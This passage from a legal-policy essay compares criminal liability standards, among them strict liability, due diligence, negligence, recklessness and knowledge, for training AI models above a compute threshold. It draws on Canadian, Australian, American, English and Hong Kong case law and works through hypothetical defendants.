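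Canada's rule against imprisonment for absolute liability comes from *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985), not from *Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The 1985 case applied the Charter of Rights to a law that imprisoned people for driving while banned, even if they did not know about the ban. In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a misleading advertising offence that carried up to five years in prison and required the accused to prove due diligence as a defence. A Canadian compute offence could therefore probably carry a prison sentence if it had a due diligence defence, but not if it had none.

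Australia's federal Criminal Code uses the same two terms slightly differently. Strict liability allows a defence of reasonable mistake of fact and absolute liability does not, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Division 6 Cases where fault elements are not required*. Either can apply to a single element of an offence. The defence is available only if the accused considered the facts and reached a mistaken but reasonable belief about them, so a developer that never thought about its total training compute could not use it.

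The drug offences enacted by the Parliament of Australia (2005) impose absolute liability for quantity. The maximum sentence for trafficking is life in prison for a "commercial" quantity, 25 years for a smaller "marketable" quantity and 10 years for the basic offence, which has no minimum quantity. The prosecution must prove that the accused was at least reckless about whether the substance was a controlled drug, but does not have to prove what they thought it weighed.

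A separate rule softens this for most of the offences, though not for imports and exports. If the accused proves that they were mistaken about the quantity, and would have been guilty of a less serious offence had their belief been correct, the jury can convict them of that offence instead, even if the belief was unreasonable. This rule would work well for the two-level compute offence described above. A developer that proved it believed its total was 0.9 × 10^26 would face one year in prison instead of ten. The rule would not help in an offence with a single threshold, because there would be no lesser offence for the jury to choose.

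### Three defendants and five standards

Suppose three defendants each helped train a different model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and nobody had a licence. The first is a chief executive who approved the training after receiving a forecast of 1.2 × 10^26. The second is an engineer who ran one stage of 2 × 10^25 operations and saw no records of the others. The third is a firm that bought a base model whose supplier said its training had taken 5 × 10^25 operations. The firm added 4 × 10^25 and thought the total was 9 × 10^25, but the base model had taken 8 × 10^25.

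| Standard | Chief executive with the forecast | Engineer who saw one run | Firm misled by its supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty, if the offence covers employees | Guilty |
| Strict liability with a due diligence defence | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Depends on what checks it can prove |
| Negligence | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty unless a reasonable firm would have found the error |
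| Recklessness | Guilty | Not guilty unless aware of a serious risk | Not guilty unless it noticed warning signs |
| Knowledge | Guilty if she believed the forecast | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The chief executive's best argument is that a forecast is only a prediction. If her engineers had always finished 20 percent below their forecasts, she might honestly have expected a total of 0.96 × 10^26. A jury that believed her would have to acquit her of any offence that required her to know the total, though it might still find her reckless. The Model Penal Code treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not.

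Strict liability produces its worst result for the engineer, who did an ordinary job and had no power to obtain a licence. *Park* suggests limiting personal liability to people with the authority to prevent the violation. A statute could do this by punishing anyone who "directs" unlicensed training, rather than everyone who takes part. The engineer could still be guilty of helping to commit the crime, but American law generally requires an accomplice to know the facts that make the conduct criminal.

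The misled firm could have checked its supplier's figure of 5 × 10^25 operations. If it had the model's parameters, it could have counted them. Suppose there were 4 × 10^11, all used for each token. The standard formula then implies about 21 trillion training tokens. If the supplier had announced that it used 33 trillion, the formula would give about 8 × 10^25 operations, and a careful firm would have asked about the difference. If the supplier had published nothing about its data, a written assurance might have been the best evidence available.

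Negligence and a due diligence defence both depend on whether the firm took reasonable care, but the prosecution must prove negligence, while the firm must prove due diligence. If the firm's emails with its supplier have disappeared and the jury cannot tell whether it made any checks, the firm is not guilty under a negligence standard but is guilty if it has to prove due diligence. A due diligence defence would therefore give developers a strong reason to document their checks.

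Courts may also treat a defence written into a statute as the only one available. In a 2020 case about a fatal workplace accident, the Hong Kong Court of Appeal allowed a contractor only the statutory defence of having done what was reasonably practicable, according to BCLP's *HK Court confirms narrow scope of defence available to proprietors* (2020). Drafters who want an honest but unreasonable mistake to reduce the sentence should say so in the statute.

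### Deliberate ignorance and what a company knows

A knowledge requirement would give executives a reason not to ask for the total training compute. American courts limit this tactic by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A chief executive who suspected that her model was over the threshold and ordered staff to stop calculating totals would meet both conditions. The engineer who never asked about other teams' work would not, because failing to ask is not a deliberate step to avoid an answer he already suspected.

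When the defendant is a company, there may be no single employee who knows the total training compute. At Northmoor, the heads of pretraining, reinforcement learning and data might each know only their own team's figure. American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, but courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what several employees knew.

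In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had not reported a customer's cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made with several smaller cheques. A federal appeals court held that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, since otherwise companies could avoid liability by dividing information among their staff. Under this approach, Northmoor would know all three figures, and jurors could easily conclude that it knew the total. But another appeals court rejected collective knowledge in a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), and a judge might be even more reluctant to use it in a criminal trial.

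English law traditionally attributed to a company only the acts and knowledge of its most senior people. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had run out of washing powder at the reduced price on its poster, and the manager had not noticed. The House of Lords accepted Tesco's due diligence defence because the company had a proper system of supervision and the manager was too junior for his failure to count as the company's own. A large developer could use the same argument if a team leader had ignored its rules on counting compute.

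Australia's federal code attributes fault to companies more broadly. Part 2.5 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995* lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its board or senior managers, or by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors could use a company's habit of keeping compute totals out of writing as evidence of such a culture.

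### Do large developers always know their compute?

Supporters of strict liability could argue that innocent developers would rarely be convicted under it, because nobody trains a model of this size by accident. Companies usually set a compute budget for their largest runs first, then use small experiments to choose the number of parameters and tokens that make the best use of it. Meta reported in 2024 that it had planned its largest Llama 3 model this way and used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining.

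The EU AI Act's duty to notify the European Commission before a model meets the threshold would make little sense if providers could not forecast how much compute they will use. Under Recital 112, companies have to allocate compute before training, so they can know before training finishes whether a model will meet the threshold.

But a company that knows its pretraining budget does not necessarily know the total that a criminal statute would count. In Northmoor's case, only the later stages took the total over the threshold. Different teams may do that work months after pretraining, and a company has little business reason to add up every stage by a particular statute's rules. The Commission allows a 30 percent error, so a developer that honestly forecasts 0.95 × 10^26 might use more than 1.2 × 10^26. Firms that build on other companies' models may not know the largest part of the total.

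The claim that large developers nearly always know their totals is therefore mostly right about pretraining but much less reliable for the full legal total. It also weakens the argument for strict liability. If the claim is true, prosecutors can usually prove knowledge from budgets and forecasts, and strict liability mainly adds convictions of developers that made a mistake. Supporters of strict liability can still reply that executives will deny having read the forecasts, or that companies will stop writing them down.

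A duty to file a forecast would answer much of that reply. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill included such a duty, and officials deciding on training permits for the most closely regulated models would also have considered whether the applicant had set a clear maximum compute budget and schedule, according to thezvi. If a senior officer had to sign the forecast and update it when the plan changed, the officer could not plausibly claim ignorance of the planned total. A developer that knowingly exceeded its registered maximum would be in much the same position as the contractor in *Gammon*, who knew the work no longer matched the plans.
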